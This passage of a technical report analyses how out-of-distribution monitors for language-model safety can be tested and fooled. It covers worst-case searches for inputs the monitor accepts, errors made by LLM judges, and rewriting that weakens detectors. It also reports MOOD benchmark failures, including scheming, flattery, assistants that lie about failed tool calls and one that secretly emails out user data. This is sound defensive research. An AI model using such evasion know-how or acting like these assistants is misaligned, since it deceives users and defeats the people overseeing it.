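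Le Lan and Dinh prove that, for practically any ranking of the inputs, some reversible change of coordinates produces densities that match it. In two or more dimensions, a change can swap the densities of a chosen inlier and a chosen outlier while leaving the overall distribution unchanged. The proof assumes a perfect model, so collecting more data or fitting a better model does not solve the problem.

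The proof covers continuous data and does not apply directly to text, because relabeling a sentence does not change its probability. But Le Lan and Dinh note that text involves similar arbitrary choices, such as how to split it into tokens. For example, if two language models both give a sentence a total log probability of −12, its perplexity is e³ ≈ 20 under the model that splits it into four tokens and e² ≈ 7 under the one that splits it into six.

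The objection applies more fully to Mahalanobis monitors, because embeddings are continuous. Rotating or stretching all the embeddings in the same way doesn't change the scores, since the covariance matrix adjusts for it, but a nonlinear transformation can reorder them. Switching to another layer or network is such a transformation, and often discards information too. Feng and colleagues found that the activations of their trained guard model worked better than those of a pretrained model, so the choice of network affects performance in practice.

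One repair is to use a ratio of two densities, because the factor |dz/dx| appears in both and cancels. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, describes a version for text that compares an input's probability under a pretrained language model with its probability under a copy fine-tuned on the reference data. The pretrained model stands in for p_out. This choice is at least an explicit guess about where outliers come from, and Le Lan and Dinh acknowledge that all such methods make such a guess.

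A tester can still minimise f, but this finds only the input where the monitor's score is lowest. Someone else has to establish whether that input is an outlier.

### Labelling what the search finds

When the StyleGAN2 generators in Evaluation-via-Generation failed, they produced noise, which still counted as an outlier. A text generator can instead drift from an unusual conversation into ordinary small talk, which is not an outlier. Searching for low scores encourages this drift, because a good monitor gives ordinary text low scores. If the operator wants to catch unsafe behaviour, the conversation may also become harmless, and the monitor is then right to accept it. With thousands of candidates to label, testers will usually use a language model as the judge.

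Even a small error rate in the judge can make the count of misses badly wrong. Suppose the monitor accepts 10,000 candidates, of which 10 are true misses. A judge that correctly confirms all 10 but wrongly confirms 2% of the other 9,990 reports about 210 misses, of which about 200 are false.

Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, analyse the same problem at Pinterest, where a language model labels a daily sample of content. If θ is the true share of violations, r the judge's recall and b its false positive rate, then

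measured share = rθ + b(1 − θ).

They calculate that when θ is 0.1%, as in the example above, a false positive rate of just 0.1% makes about half of the judge's positives false. Solving the equation for θ gives a correction:

θ = (measured share − b) / (r − b).

In the example, the measured share is 2.098%, and the correction recovers the 10 true misses if the tester knows that b is exactly 2%. If the tester assumes 1.9% instead, the correction gives 20 misses, and if the tester assumes 2.1%, it gives a number slightly below zero. Estimating b to within 0.05 percentage points would take about 300,000 candidates with known labels.

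Having people read the 210 candidates the judge confirmed and discard the false ones takes much less work. This works only if the judge's recall is good, since nobody reads what the judge rejected. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of agents that handle transactions in conversation, reports a batch in which the judge found no defects and human reviewers confirmed 23. The correction formula cannot be applied to such a batch because it requires some positive verdicts. A search that ends with no confirmed misses is therefore weak evidence for the monitor unless the tester has measured the judge's recall.

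Even 2% may be optimistic, because a judge can do worse on the unusual text that a search produces than on the text its developers used to check it. In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), people labelled 6,642 outputs that an automatic judge had marked as harmful in adversarial tests of language models, and considered only 1,437 of them (22%) harmful. Some of the tests generate many candidates for each request and count a success if the judge accepts any of them, so they also accumulate the judge's mistakes. In one comparison, the method with the highest reported success rate had the lowest once the researchers allowed for false positives. Using several judges did not reliably fix the problem, because on some kinds of request they agreed almost unanimously and were still wrong. These judges rated harm, and unfamiliarity is probably harder to rate.

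A tester can avoid part of the problem by restricting the generator. In MOOD's training data, function calls always succeed. A program could insert a fixed error message from the function, as in the playlist conversation, and let the generator write everything else. Every conversation would then contain a situation missing from the training data, and no judge would have to confirm it. This is the text equivalent of the affine and colour models. However, the variation model would be narrow, and someone would still have to check whether the assistant's reply is deceptive.

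### No natural small ball

Both kinds of test also exploit the continuity of images. *Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing* (2018) identifies two difficulties with text: it is not clear how to measure the distance between two sentences, and a search cannot simply follow a gradient, because there is nothing halfway between one word and another. Text also has no counterpart to a change of 1/255 in a colour value, because, as Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) note in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, a reader can always tell two different texts apart.

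Researchers use two substitutes. The first is edit distance, usually the Levenshtein distance, which is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one text into another. *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) points out that it satisfies the mathematical rules for a distance, but *AdaptDel* (2025) notes that edit distance can break these rules if the tester allows only some kinds of edit. For example, deletions alone can turn a long text into a short one, but not the reverse.

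The image test needs no labelling because it assumes that a slightly altered outlier is still an outlier. This assumption is unreliable for text, because the number of edits is a poor measure of how much the meaning changes. Turning "I can help" into "I can't help" takes two character edits, while a faithful paraphrase may take fifty.

A computer can list every text within a small edit distance. A text of 100 characters, written with 26 letters and a space, has about 5,300 neighbours at one edit and about 14 million at two. Scoring all the neighbours at one edit gives a complete proof for that distance without interval bounds. Some proofs avoid this listing, but they are still weak. Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025), in *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, trained a classifier of news articles for which they could verify a correct and stable answer on 38.80% of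 articles at one edit and 13.93% at two.

The second substitute is embedding distance. A network turns each text into a vector, and the tester allows only changes that keep the vectors similar. *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples* (2020) points out that this network can be wrong too, whereas edit distance is exact. The two word-substitution attacks that Morris and colleagues tested both used embeddings to keep the replacement words similar, but people gave them average ratings of only 3.28 and 2.70 for preserving the meaning, on a scale where 4 means "agree".

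Even with a perfect measure of meaning, we could not tell whether a text is still an outlier, as the Swahili conversations show. Replacing a single word can change whether a text is an outlier while preserving its meaning. Morris and colleagues give the example of replacing "why" with "wherefore", which can turn a modern sentence into an early modern one.

With a Mahalanobis monitor, embedding distance can make the test circular. If the tester measures similarity with the monitor's own embeddings, then

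|D(v) − D(v_out)| ≤ ‖v − v_out‖ / σ_min,

where σ_min is the smallest standard deviation of the reference embeddings in any direction. For a known outlier with a distance D of 4, a permitted change of 0.5 and a σ_min of 1, no text within the limit can score below 3.5. A monitor with a threshold of 3.03 passes whatever the texts are. In real embeddings σ_min is often tiny, which makes the bound loose, but a tester should still measure similarity with a different network.

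A generative search doesn't need a norm ball, but it works better when small edits to a text change the score only slightly. Replacing one word in a conversation may barely change the score or change it a lot. The less similar the scores of neighbouring texts are, the closer the search comes to drawing texts independently at random.

### When plausibility and acceptance coincide

A natural text version of the search gives each text x a probability

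π(x) ∝ p_LM(x) · exp( −f(x)/T ),

where p_LM(x) is the probability of the text under a language model, f is the monitor's score and T is the temperature. The second factor is the same as for images. The first factor takes over the role of the image generator, which also produces some outputs more often than others when one draws codes at random.

The temperature T sets the balance between the two factors. Suppose that text A is 1,000 times as probable as text B under the language model, but B's score is lower by 3. At T = 1, the second factor multiplies B's probability relative to A's by e³ ≈ 20, so A is still about 50 times as probable as B. At T = 0.25, it multiplies it by e¹² ≈ 163,000, so B becomes about 163 times as probable as A.

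Lowering T has a more serious effect for text than for images. An image search can only return images that the generator can produce. A language model gives every string some probability, so as T approaches zero the search may return any string, including gibberish. The tester has to keep T well above zero or set a minimum plausibility, and the result depends on the value they choose.

For a perplexity monitor, the two factors are nearly the same quantity. Let f be the logarithm of the perplexity, which ranks texts in the same order as perplexity itself. If the monitor's language model gives a text of n tokens the probability q(x), then

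f(x) = −(1/n) log q(x), so exp( −f(x)/T ) = q(x)^(1/(nT)).

If the same language model also supplies plausibility, p_LM equals q and the target becomes

π(x) ∝ q(x)^(1 + 1/(nT)).

With 50 tokens and T = 0.02, the exponent is 2. A text that was ten times as probable as another becomes a hundred times as probable, so the monitor's score only strengthens the preference for ordinary text. Among texts of equal length, the monitor accepts the most plausible one most confidently.

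If the tester admits only plausible text, a perplexity monitor will accept nearly all of it, however well or badly the monitor works, so the result is known before the test is run. Some of these texts may be outliers in another sense, such as a fluent lie about a failed function call, but no search is needed to see that perplexity is a poor measure of such outliers.

Using two different language models helps a little. Feng and colleagues fine-tune the monitor's model on safe conversations, so a general-purpose model could be used to score plausibility. Some texts would then be likely under one model and unlikely under the other. The two models will still assign similar likelihoods to most text if they were trained on similar data.

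A Mahalanobis score depends on where the network places a text, and fluent text can lie far from the centre. The guard model combined with perplexity flagged 10.9% of the Swahili conversations, far fewer than the guard model combined with Mahalanobis distance. Strange text can also lie close to the centre if the network discards whatever makes it strange, as with the dogs that looked like cats. The assumption holds for this type of monitor, and a plausible outlier with a low score is a real discovery.

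### Scores that change from run to run

An image always gets the same score from a given monitor. Feng and colleagues' monitors read the whole conversation, including the assistant's reply, which is normally sampled at random. If x is the user's side of the conversation and y is the reply, the score is f(x, y), so the same x can get different scores on different runs.

A search that keeps the lowest score it has seen will partly select for luck. Imagine 2,000 prompts, each of which the monitor flags 99% of the time. Running each prompt once would produce about 20 misses, although none of these prompts is any worse than the others. The repair is to run every find again with new replies and report its miss rate,

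m(x) = P( f(x, y) ≤ t ),

where t is the threshold. If 100 new replies produce no miss, the true miss rate is probably below 3%.

The average score is a poor substitute for the miss rate. If one prompt always scores 2 and another scores 0 or 4 with equal probability, both average 2. A monitor that flags scores above 1 never misses the first prompt but misses the second prompt half the time.

The tester could also treat a finished conversation, reply included, as a single fixed input. The score is then constant, but plausibility becomes more complicated. A user's message is plausible if some user might write it, while a reply is plausible only if the deployed model might produce it. The factor p_LM(x) has to become

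p_user(x) · p_model(y | x),

and only the deployed model can supply the second part. A reply written by some other language model may read perfectly well and still be one that the deployed model would never give. In longer conversations, each new user message also depends on the previous reply, so the tester has to simulate the user as well.

### From a miss to harm

A traffic-sign classifier has no right answer for a picture of a cat, so every such input that the monitor misses leads to an error. A language model can often deal sensibly with input that its developers did not foresee, such as the harmless Swahili conversations. Li and colleagues draw a similar distinction, saying that when an input has changed only slightly, many applications need a model that copes with it more than a monitor that flags it.

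For a language model, an unfamiliar input causes harm only if three things happen together:

P(harm) = P(monitor accepts) × P(model misbehaves | monitor accepts) × P(guard model accepts | both of these).

Suppose a search finds 1,000 confirmed misses, the model misbehaves in 50 of them, and the guard model catches 30 of those 50. The other 20 failures reach a user. Reporting 1,000 misses would greatly exaggerate the danger, but reporting only the 20 failures would hide how much the system depends on its other defences.

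Multiplying the separately measured miss rates of the OOD monitor and the guard model gives the share of unsafe conversations that both miss only if their errors are independent. If the OOD monitor misses 50% of unsafe conversations and the guard model misses 40%, both miss 20% if their errors are independent, but as many as 40% if the OOD monitor misses every one that the guard model misses. Some correlation is likely in Feng and colleagues' design, because their Mahalanobis distance uses the guard model's own activations.

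Their design also has no separate OOD verdict. It flags a conversation when

S_guard(x) + λ S_OOD(x) > t,

where λ is the largest weight that doesn't reduce recall on familiar unsafe conversations at a 1% false positive rate. A conversation with a very low OOD score can still set off an alarm if the guard model gives it a high score. Someone who wants to test this system has to search for low values of the sum, because a search on S_OOD alone would return many conversations that the system in fact flags.

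### The case for running the search anyway

Yoon and colleagues expected their method to extend to other kinds of data, given a suitable generator, and to improve as generators improved. Both expectations are reasonable for text. The method needs only the monitor's scores, which a developer can read as often as necessary, so it doesn't need gradients between discrete words. Generators have also improved since the ones that produced 32-by-32-pixel images of house numbers. Current language models write fluent conversations on almost any subject, so unrecognisable output should be much less of a problem than it was for images. If each step generates a 500-token conversation, the ten million steps used in the image experiments would require about five billion tokens, which a large developer could afford.

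Better generators do not solve the labelling problem and may make it worse. A fluent conversation that has drifted back into distribution is harder to discard than gibberish, because it can easily be mistaken for an out-of-distribution input that the monitor missed. Better generators also can't supply a reference distribution.

The search therefore suits a monitor with a narrow task. For example, a bank might fit a Mahalanobis monitor to a fixed set of approved customer-service conversations. A tester could have a generator write requests on subjects outside that set, ask people to read the confirmed misses, and rerun each one with new replies. For a general-purpose assistant, nobody can list what the reference data leave out, so two careful testers could disagree about whether the search had found any misses.

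## Experiments on monitors for language models

No published study seems to run both a norm-bounded test and a generative worst-case search on the same OOD monitor for a language model. Most of the evidence comes from fixed collections of conversations that nobody selected for their low scores. Bailey, Serrano and colleagues (2024) probably come closest to a worst case. They report in *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses* that inputs optimised against monitors of a model's internal activations can defeat those monitors. The available comparison of small edits with complete rewriting comes from a neighbouring field, the detection of machine-written text.

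### Seven failures missing from the training data

The MOOD benchmark covers a wider range of failures than earlier work on OOD monitors for language models, which mostly dealt with jailbreaks. Developers train existing guard models on huge safety datasets that may already include any failure a tester thinks of, so Feng and colleagues trained their own monitors on a restricted dataset. They took prompts from HH-RLHF, a public collection of conversations with an assistant, and had a language model write replies with a specified degree of harmful intent. A second model then scored how harmful each reply actually was. This produced 85,164 training conversations, each labeled safe or unsafe.

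Seven kinds of failure appear only in the test data. In four of them, the prompts are unlike the training prompts: jailbreaks, coding requests that the assistant answers with insecure code, and two kinds of deception about function calls. In the "missing tools" set, the assistant pretends that a function exists or that a failed call succeeded. In the "hidden calls" set, it takes an extra action without telling the user. For example, when a user asks whether 17 is prime, the assistant emails out the conversation log and the user's profile before answering. In the other three sets, the prompts resemble the training prompts and only the replies are new. These are scheming (the assistant's visible reasoning reveals a hidden harmful aim), extreme flattery, and controlling advice that leaves the user worse off.

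The table shows recall in percent at a 1% false positive rate for monitors built on Gemma 2 9B, an open model with nine billion parameters. The last row was calculated for this report from the published figures.

| Test set | Conversations | Guard model | With perplexity | With Mahalanobis | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar unsafe conversations | 784 | 90.8 | 91.1 | 91.3 | 91.1 |
| Jailbreaks | 583 | 46.3 | 61.1 | 64.7 | 70.0 |
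| Missing tools | 1,458 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 2.7 | 0.7 |
| Hidden calls | 1,488 | 2.8 | 0.1 | 8.5 | 2.2 |
| Insecure code | 1,998 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 1.8 | 0.6 |
| Scheming | 1,006 | 37.1 | 45.7 | 47.7 | 51.4 |
| Extreme flattery | 2,203 | 49.9 | 58.6 | 53.8 | 59.9 |
| Controlling advice | 1,499 | 82.7 | 88.1 | 87.8 | 89.7 |
| Average of all eight sets | | 38.8 | 43.1 | 44.8 | 45.7 |
| Average of the seven unseen failures | | 31.3 | 36.3 | 38.1 | 39.2 |

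The published averages, 38.8% for the guard model and 45.7% with both OOD scores, include the familiar unsafe conversations as an eighth set. Without that set, the averages fall to 31.3% and 39.2%, and the gain from OOD detection rises slightly, from 6.9 points to 7.9. The published averages therefore overstate how many of the unforeseen failures the monitors catch.

Jailbreaks account for over two-fifths of the gain. On three of the seven sets, the combined monitor is close to useless. Flagging conversations at random would give a recall of 1% at this threshold, and the combined monitor does worse than that on missing tools and insecure code. The guard model probably learned to treat function calls as safe, since they always succeed in its training data and are always labeled "safe". The Mahalanobis score alone helps a little, but averaging it with perplexity reduces recall on hidden calls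 from 8.5% to 2.2%.

Feng and colleagues also checked whether the seven failures were absent from the training data by having a language model judge a sample of conversations. The judge flagged the intended failure in 92.8% to 100% of each test set. In the guard model's training data, it flagged controlling advice in 7.8% of the sample and each of the other failures in less than 3%. Feng and colleagues attribute most of these training-data matches to mistakes by the judge. However, the guard model does best on the controlling-advice test set, and part of that success may come from having seen similar examples in training.

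### How much the gain depends on the set-up

The benefit shrinks for an operator who can tolerate very few false alarms. At a false positive rate of 0.5%, adding both OOD scores raised average recall only from 33.7% to 35.5%. At 2%, adding the Mahalanobis distance raised it from 44.1% to 56.3%. (These averages come from a separate table, whose figures at 1% differ slightly from the main results.)

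The result also depends on which activations the Mahalanobis distance uses. Feng and colleagues tried six versions, which took activations from either the pretrained model or the trained guard model and combined them across tokens in different ways. The best version used the guard model's activations at the last token and reached the 44.8% in the table. The other five reached between 39.3% and 40.6%, hardly more than the guard model alone. Feng and colleagues plausibly attribute the gap to the guard model's training, which attaches the safety verdict to the last token. A developer who picked one of the other versions would have concluded that Mahalanobis distance barely helps.

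Larger models generally did better, but adding OOD scores could make up for a large difference in size. In the Qwen2.5 family, a 1.5-billion-parameter model with both OOD scores averaged 36.7%, while a 32-billion-parameter guard model without them averaged 36.0%. But adding both scores improved the largest Gemma model by only 0.4 points. Feng and colleagues suspect that their training settings did not suit a model of that size.

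Taking the highest score from an ensemble of five trained guard models gave an average recall of 37.1%, slightly below that of one guard model. The hope was that the models would score unfamiliar conversations differently, but their scores were highly correlated.

Feng and colleagues plotted the main directions of variation in the guard model's activations to see why the Mahalanobis distance helps more on some failures than on others. Familiar conversations lie roughly along a line from safe to unsafe. Flattery and controlling advice fall on the same line, so their activations look familiar and the distance adds little. Function calls and insecure code lie further from the line and have the largest relative gains, though from a base near zero. Because the guard model learned to separate safe from unsafe, its activations may discard differences irrelevant to that task.

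These recall figures describe typical conversations in each set. A monitor with 70% recall on jailbreaks could still have near-zero recall on the jailbreaks that a worst-case search would find.

### How few odd tokens perplexity can detect

In one of the missing-tools conversations, the assistant's only function calculates mortgage payments. The user asks for a pizza, and the assistant calculates the payments on a $50,000 loan. The response is absurd, but almost every token in it is an ordinary part of a mortgage calculation. Only a few tokens have high perplexity, compared with many in a flattering reply.

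A calculation shows how strong the dilution is. A token's surprise is −log p, measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. A token with a surprise of 2 nats had a probability of about 1 in 7, and one with a surprise of 8 nats had a probability of about 1 in 3,000. If a conversation has 390 tokens at 2 nats and 10 at 8 nats, its average surprise is

(390 × 2 + 10 × 8) / 400 = 2.15.

The perplexity rises from e² ≈ 7.4 to e^2.15 ≈ 8.6. Whether a monitor flags this depends on how much safe conversations vary. If the average surprise of safe conversations is normally distributed with a mean of 2 nats and a standard deviation of 0.2, the threshold for a 1% false positive rate is about 2.47 nats. This conversation, at 2.15 nats, is well below it. The monitor would flag the conversation only if it had 32 of the very odd tokens instead of 10.

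Scoring only the assistant's last reply would reduce the dilution. If that reply has 40 tokens, including the 10 odd ones, its average surprise is 3.5. But averages over short texts vary more. If the surprises of different tokens were independent, the standard deviation of the average for 40-token replies would be about 0.63 and the threshold about 3.47, so the monitor would only just flag the reply.

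Using the highest token surprisal instead of the average would remove the dilution, but names, numbers and misspellings also have high surprisal, so the threshold would have to rise to keep false alarms at 1%. No way of combining the token scores helps if the false statement itself consists of likely words.

### Why twenty Swahili conversations made such a difference

Adding 20 Swahili examples to the tens of thousands of examples in the reference data cut the Mahalanobis monitor's false-alarm rate on Swahili from 98.4% to 7.6%. The covariance matrix is a likely explanation for why so few examples had such a large effect.

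Suppose that Swahili conversations differ from the reference data by a distance δ in one direction, and that the n reference conversations have a small variance s² in that direction. Adding m Swahili examples raises the variance to about s² + (m/n)δ². The direction then contributes

δ² / ( s² + (m/n)δ² ) < n/m

to the squared distance D² of a new Swahili conversation. If n is 40,000 and m is 20, the contribution cannot exceed 2,000, however large δ is. Typical distances in these experiments are between 50 and 100, so D² is between 2,500 and 10,000 in total. Swahili can no longer push a conversation far outside the usual range by itself.

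The same limit applies to harmful conversations in Swahili. Average recall on unsafe conversations did not fall after the change, but none of the unsafe test sets is in Swahili. The experiment therefore shows that a developer can easily remove a known kind of false alarm, but not whether the monitor then starts to miss unsafe conversations of that kind, which the guard model would have to catch.

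Another monitor in MOOD avoided most of these false alarms from the start. Feng and colleagues prompted a language model to rate how certain it was that a conversation was acceptable, and added this rating to the guard model's score. The combination flagged 1.1% of the Swahili conversations and averaged 41.2% recall over the eight unsafe sets. It achieved about a third of the recall gain from adding both OOD scores, with almost no extra alarms on Swahili.

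### A monitor fitted only to safe prompts

Unlike MOOD, *Trust The Typical* uses no guard model, because Ganguly and colleagues assume that harmful prompts must be atypical. Their monitor, T3, embeds each prompt with three language models and examines its neighbours in each embedding space.

Around each of the m safe reference prompts, T3 draws a ball just large enough to reach the prompt's k nearest neighbours in the reference data. It draws a similar ball around the new prompt, reaching its k nearest neighbours among the other prompts under test. It then computes four numbers:

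- whether the new prompt lies inside at least one reference ball
- how many reference balls contain it, divided by k × m
- what share of the reference prompts lie inside the new prompt's own ball
- whether that ball contains any reference prompt at all.

Three embedding models give twelve numbers per prompt. A standard density model or one-class classifier, fitted only to safe prompts, then tests whether these numbers are unusual.

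Ganguly and colleagues define the paper's main error rate as the share of safe prompts flagged when the monitor catches 95% of harmful ones, but the published values instead fit the share of harmful prompts missed when the monitor accepts 95% of safe ones. In a test with 46 harmful prompts and 250 safe ones, the rate is 4.35%, which matches 2 of the harmful prompts but no whole number of the safe ones. In another test, with 600 harmful prompts and 1,500 safe ones, the rate is 22.17%, which matches 133 of the harmful prompts and again no whole number of the safe ones. The table below therefore treats the figures as the share of harmful prompts missed at a 5% false positive rate. It shows the version of T3 that uses a one-class classifier.

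| Test set | AUROC | Harmful prompts missed |
|---|---|---|
| OffensEval (offensive social media posts) | 0.994 | 2.0% |
| AdvBench | 0.958 | 17.3% |
| OR-Bench | 0.934 | 25.2% |
| JailbreakBench | 0.862 | 45.4% |
| HarmBench | 0.810 | 58.5% |
| MaliciousInstruct | 0.759 | 68.0% |
| BeaverTails | 0.608 | 87.6% |
| XSTest | 0.580 | 87.6% |

T3 does very well on offensive posts but badly on BeaverTails and XSTest, where DuoGuard, an ordinary guard model, has AUROCs of 0.852 and 0.842. This suggests that harmful prompts don't have to be atypical, because if they did, T3 should do well on all of these datasets.

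Even the good results may be partly due to the safe and offensive texts coming from different sources. The safe prompts are mostly instructions to an assistant, while OffensEval consists of social media posts. A monitor could separate the two by style without detecting offensiveness, and ruling this out would require testing it on harmless posts. In OR-Bench, the safe prompts are deliberately close to harmful ones, and T3 misses about a quarter of the toxic prompts. On HH-RLHF, where the preferred and rejected replies to a prompt can differ by a single word, no method does much better than chance. Ganguly and colleagues attribute this to the data, because many of the "safe" replies contain profanity. That explanation is fair, but it means the method depends on safe and harmful text already being far apart.

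T3's almost identical AUROC in 14 languages raises a similar doubt. The results do not separate harmless prompts by language, so we can't tell whether T3 would treat a harmless question in Korean the way MOOD's Mahalanobis monitor treated Swahili.

### Whether anyone tested T3 on typical-looking prompts

Ganguly and colleagues tested T3 on harmful requests written to look harmless, using 46 prompts from HILL, an existing collection of such requests rewritten as study questions. T3 missed 2 of the 46, with an AUROC of about 0.98. This is evidence against the simplest objection, that polite and educational wording is enough to make a prompt typical.

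The test of T3 on the HILL prompts is far from a worst case. The prompts were written to exploit the helpfulness of language models, not to get low scores from T3, and nobody searched for prompts that would score lower. The sample is also small. With 2 misses out of 46, the true miss rate for such prompts could be anywhere from about 1% to 15%.

Another problem is that T3's score for a prompt depends on the other prompts in the test. If 500 harmful prompts on similar subjects are tested together, each one's nearest neighbours are other harmful prompts, so its ball is small and contains no safe reference prompts, which makes it look atypical. If one of them is tested among 500 ordinary questions instead, its ball must be large enough to reach those questions. The larger ball will probably include some reference prompts, so the same prompt will look more typical.

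Some of T3's measures depend on the other prompts in the test set. Without these measures, T3 missed 21% to 35% of harmful prompts on four test sets, compared with 0.1% to 1.6% with them. In use, a harmful prompt will usually arrive among ordinary ones, so the lower range may be too optimistic. A worst-case search would also have to keep the other prompts fixed, because changing them might lower a prompt's score even if the prompt itself stayed the same.

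Computing time would not prevent such a search. T3 took about 0.16 seconds to score 64 texts on one H200 graphics card. At that speed, it could score ten million candidates in about seven hours. Each image search in Evaluation-via-Generation used that many candidates. Generating the candidates would take longer than scoring them.

### Guard models on prompts they have not seen

Guard models have a similar weakness on new prompts. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, compared ten of them on published and newly written prompts. The accuracy of the model that scored highest overall fell from 91.0% on the published prompts to 33.8% on the new ones, while the most consistent model lost only 6.5 points. Developers may have trained on the published prompts, but the new prompts may also have been harder.

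MOOD avoids this ambiguity because Feng and colleagues controlled the training data. This also let them test whether training a guard model on a wider range of failures helps it recognise one it wasn't trained on. For each kind of failure, they trained one guard model on all six of the others. They compared it with six separate guard models, each trained on the original data plus one of those other failures, and counted a conversation as caught if any of the six flagged it. If training on the failures together helps a model recognise unsafe behaviour more generally, the single model should catch more conversations than the six combined.

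For Gemma 2 9B, training a single model on diverse data clearly improved recall on two of the seven failures, from 58.4% to 81.6% on scheming and from 23.5% to 40.7% on hidden calls. Recall fell from 68.6% to 61.2% on jailbreaks and stayed below 2% on insecure code. Feng and colleagues conclude that diverse data helps only with some failures. However, the comparison is somewhat unfair to the single model, because each of the six separate models is allowed to flag 1% of safe conversations. Together they can flag up to 6%, while the single model is limited to 1%. Diversity may therefore help more than these figures suggest, though it is unlikely to make the monitor effective on insecure code.

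### Noise and rewriting in the detection of machine-written text

Detectors of machine-written text estimate whether a person or a language model wrote a passage. Researchers often test them with typos and other surface noise, which resemble norm-bounded perturbations, and with automatic rewrites, which resemble a generator's output. They usually don't search for the worst case in either test.

*Steer-to-Detect* (Liang and Li, 2026) introduces S2D, a detector that adds a learned vector to a language model's internal activations to move human and machine writing further apart, then checks which group a text is closer to. The table gives the percentage of machine-written texts that S2D and three other detectors caught at a 1% false positive rate.

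| Detector | Original text | Character noise | Word noise | Translation and back | Paraphrasing by DIPPER | Polishing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S2D | 96.7 | 90.5 | 90.9 | 67.3 | 84.9 | 23.6 |
| RepreGuard | 85.3 | 83.9 | 78.7 | 45.3 | 73.7 | 10.5 |
| Binoculars | 62.8 | 57.7 | 58.7 | 53.7 | 58.1 | 0.5 |
| L2D | 88.3 | 15.2 | 80.1 | 15.7 | 3.2 | 1.2 |

Polishing hurts the performance of all four detectors more than any other change. They perform well under surface noise, except for L2D, whose performance collapses under character noise. But the kind of rewriting matters as much as the difference between noise and rewriting. S2D still catches 84.9% of texts rewritten by DIPPER, a paraphrasing program, but only 23.6% of polished texts, so a tester who used only DIPPER would think S2D was robust.

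Teja, Yadagiri and colleagues (2025) draw a similar contrast in *Modeling the Attack*, concluding that a detector they trained on altered texts resists surface noise but fails against rewriting that preserves the meaning. Recall at a 1% false positive rate fell to 48.8% under a mixture of sentence-level changes. But it was also just 59.3% under mixed character noise, and one character-level change alone reduced it to 43.5%, lower than any kind of rewriting did, so their detailed recall results support only the claim about rewriting. The contrast is clearer in the AUROC, which was 0.967 for that character-level change and 0.935 for paraphrases.

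The recall figures are also imprecise. The dataset has 1,087 human texts, and a tenth of them, about 109, went into the test set. A false positive rate of 1% therefore corresponds to about one human text, so a single unusual text could shift every recall figure.

"Character noise" also varies between studies. Both studies tested Binoculars, which flags text that is predictable to language models. It fell from 85.7% to 14.2% under Teja and colleagues' mixed character noise, but only from 62.8% to 57.7% in Liang and Li's experiments. For images, a radius such as 8/255 at least lets two groups apply noise of the same size. These text experiments have no common measure of noise size.

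Teja and colleagues had more success with a detector that converts a text to a standard form and measures how much the conversion changed it. It caught 82.6% of machine-written texts under the mixture of sentence-level changes that had reduced the other detector to 48.8%. They have not yet tested it against changes designed to keep this measure small, a test that several image monitors failed.

### Why the analogy is imperfect

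The same edit can have opposite effects on detectors of machine-written text and on OOD monitors. Many detectors treat low perplexity as a sign that a machine wrote the text, because language models tend to write predictable text. Typos raise the perplexity and make a machine's text look human. A perplexity-based OOD monitor flags high perplexity, so typos would make an outlier easier to catch, while rewriting it to be more fluent would make it harder to catch. The results for rewriting are therefore a better guide to OOD monitors than the results for noise such as typos.

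Zeng, Tang and colleagues (2025) use a more closely related method in *Human Texts Are Outliers*, where they adapt their detectors from OOD detection. They argue that machine-written text forms a compact group while human writing is too varied to describe, so they treat machine text as the inliers. One version, DeepSVDD, trains a network to place machine-written texts close to a central point and flags texts far from it as human. A second training objective uses labels for both groups to push human and machine texts apart, so the detector also learns from human texts.

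DeepSVDD reached an AUROC of 0.983 on one large collection and 0.947 on another, RAID, which includes paraphrased, misspelt and otherwise altered texts. An ordinary classifier scored 0.890 and 0.845. This is encouraging for OOD methods on text, but the main results for RAID combine all the alterations, so they do not show whether noise or rewriting lowers performance more. Some comparisons with other detectors are also unreliable. For example, the paper gives the AUROC of Binoculars on RAID as 0.824 in the main table and 0.724 in the discussion.

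DeepSVDD misses a machine-written text when that text, an inlier, looks like an outlier. An OOD monitor fails in the opposite direction, by accepting an outlier as an inlier. This failure is probably harder to cause, because many changes make a typical text less typical, but comparatively few move a strange text into the small region that the monitor classifies as in-distribution. If so, OOD monitors are less vulnerable than the failures of machine-text detectors suggest.

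### Whether the generator or the search does the damage

In other settings, rewriting is nearly harmless. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) altered the questions in standard benchmarks and measured how much accuracy language models lost. They had GPT-4o paraphrase the questions in three ways, without searching for paraphrases that caused errors. Human annotators and model judges found that nearly all the alterations preserved the necessary information.

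The table shows some of the results for six multiple-choice benchmarks. Each value is an average over the benchmarks, using only the most harmful change of each kind for each benchmark.

| Model | Points lost to word-level changes | Points lost to paraphrases |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 5.7 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 7.5 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 0.0 |

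Word-level changes, such as typos and merged words, hurt the performance of every model more than paraphrases did, although the gap was fairly small for GPT-5. Romanou and colleagues offer two explanations for the smaller effect of paraphrases. The models may be robust to rewording, or GPT-4o may have made the questions easier by putting them into more standard language. The models tested are not the newest, and they were answering questions rather than acting as monitors.

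The contrast with machine-text detectors probably arises because a paraphrase keeps the meaning, which a model needs to answer a question, but changes the wording, which a detector uses to recognise a machine's style. Polishing reduced S2D's recall by three-quarters without any search, so a generator alone can severely weaken a detector whose score depends on wording.

Perplexity depends on wording by definition. The Swahili experiment shows that a Mahalanobis score can also depend on wording, but in that experiment translation made inliers look like outliers. None of these experiments measures how often rewriting a real outlier makes an OOD monitor accept it.

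A tester could separate the effect of the generator from the effect of guidance by measuring four miss rates on the same outliers. The first is for the original texts, and the second is for one random rewrite of each. The third counts a miss if the monitor accepts any of, say, 100 random rewrites of a text, and the fourth does the same for 100 candidates from a guided search. The difference between the first two rates is the effect of the generator, and the difference between the last two is the effect of guidance.

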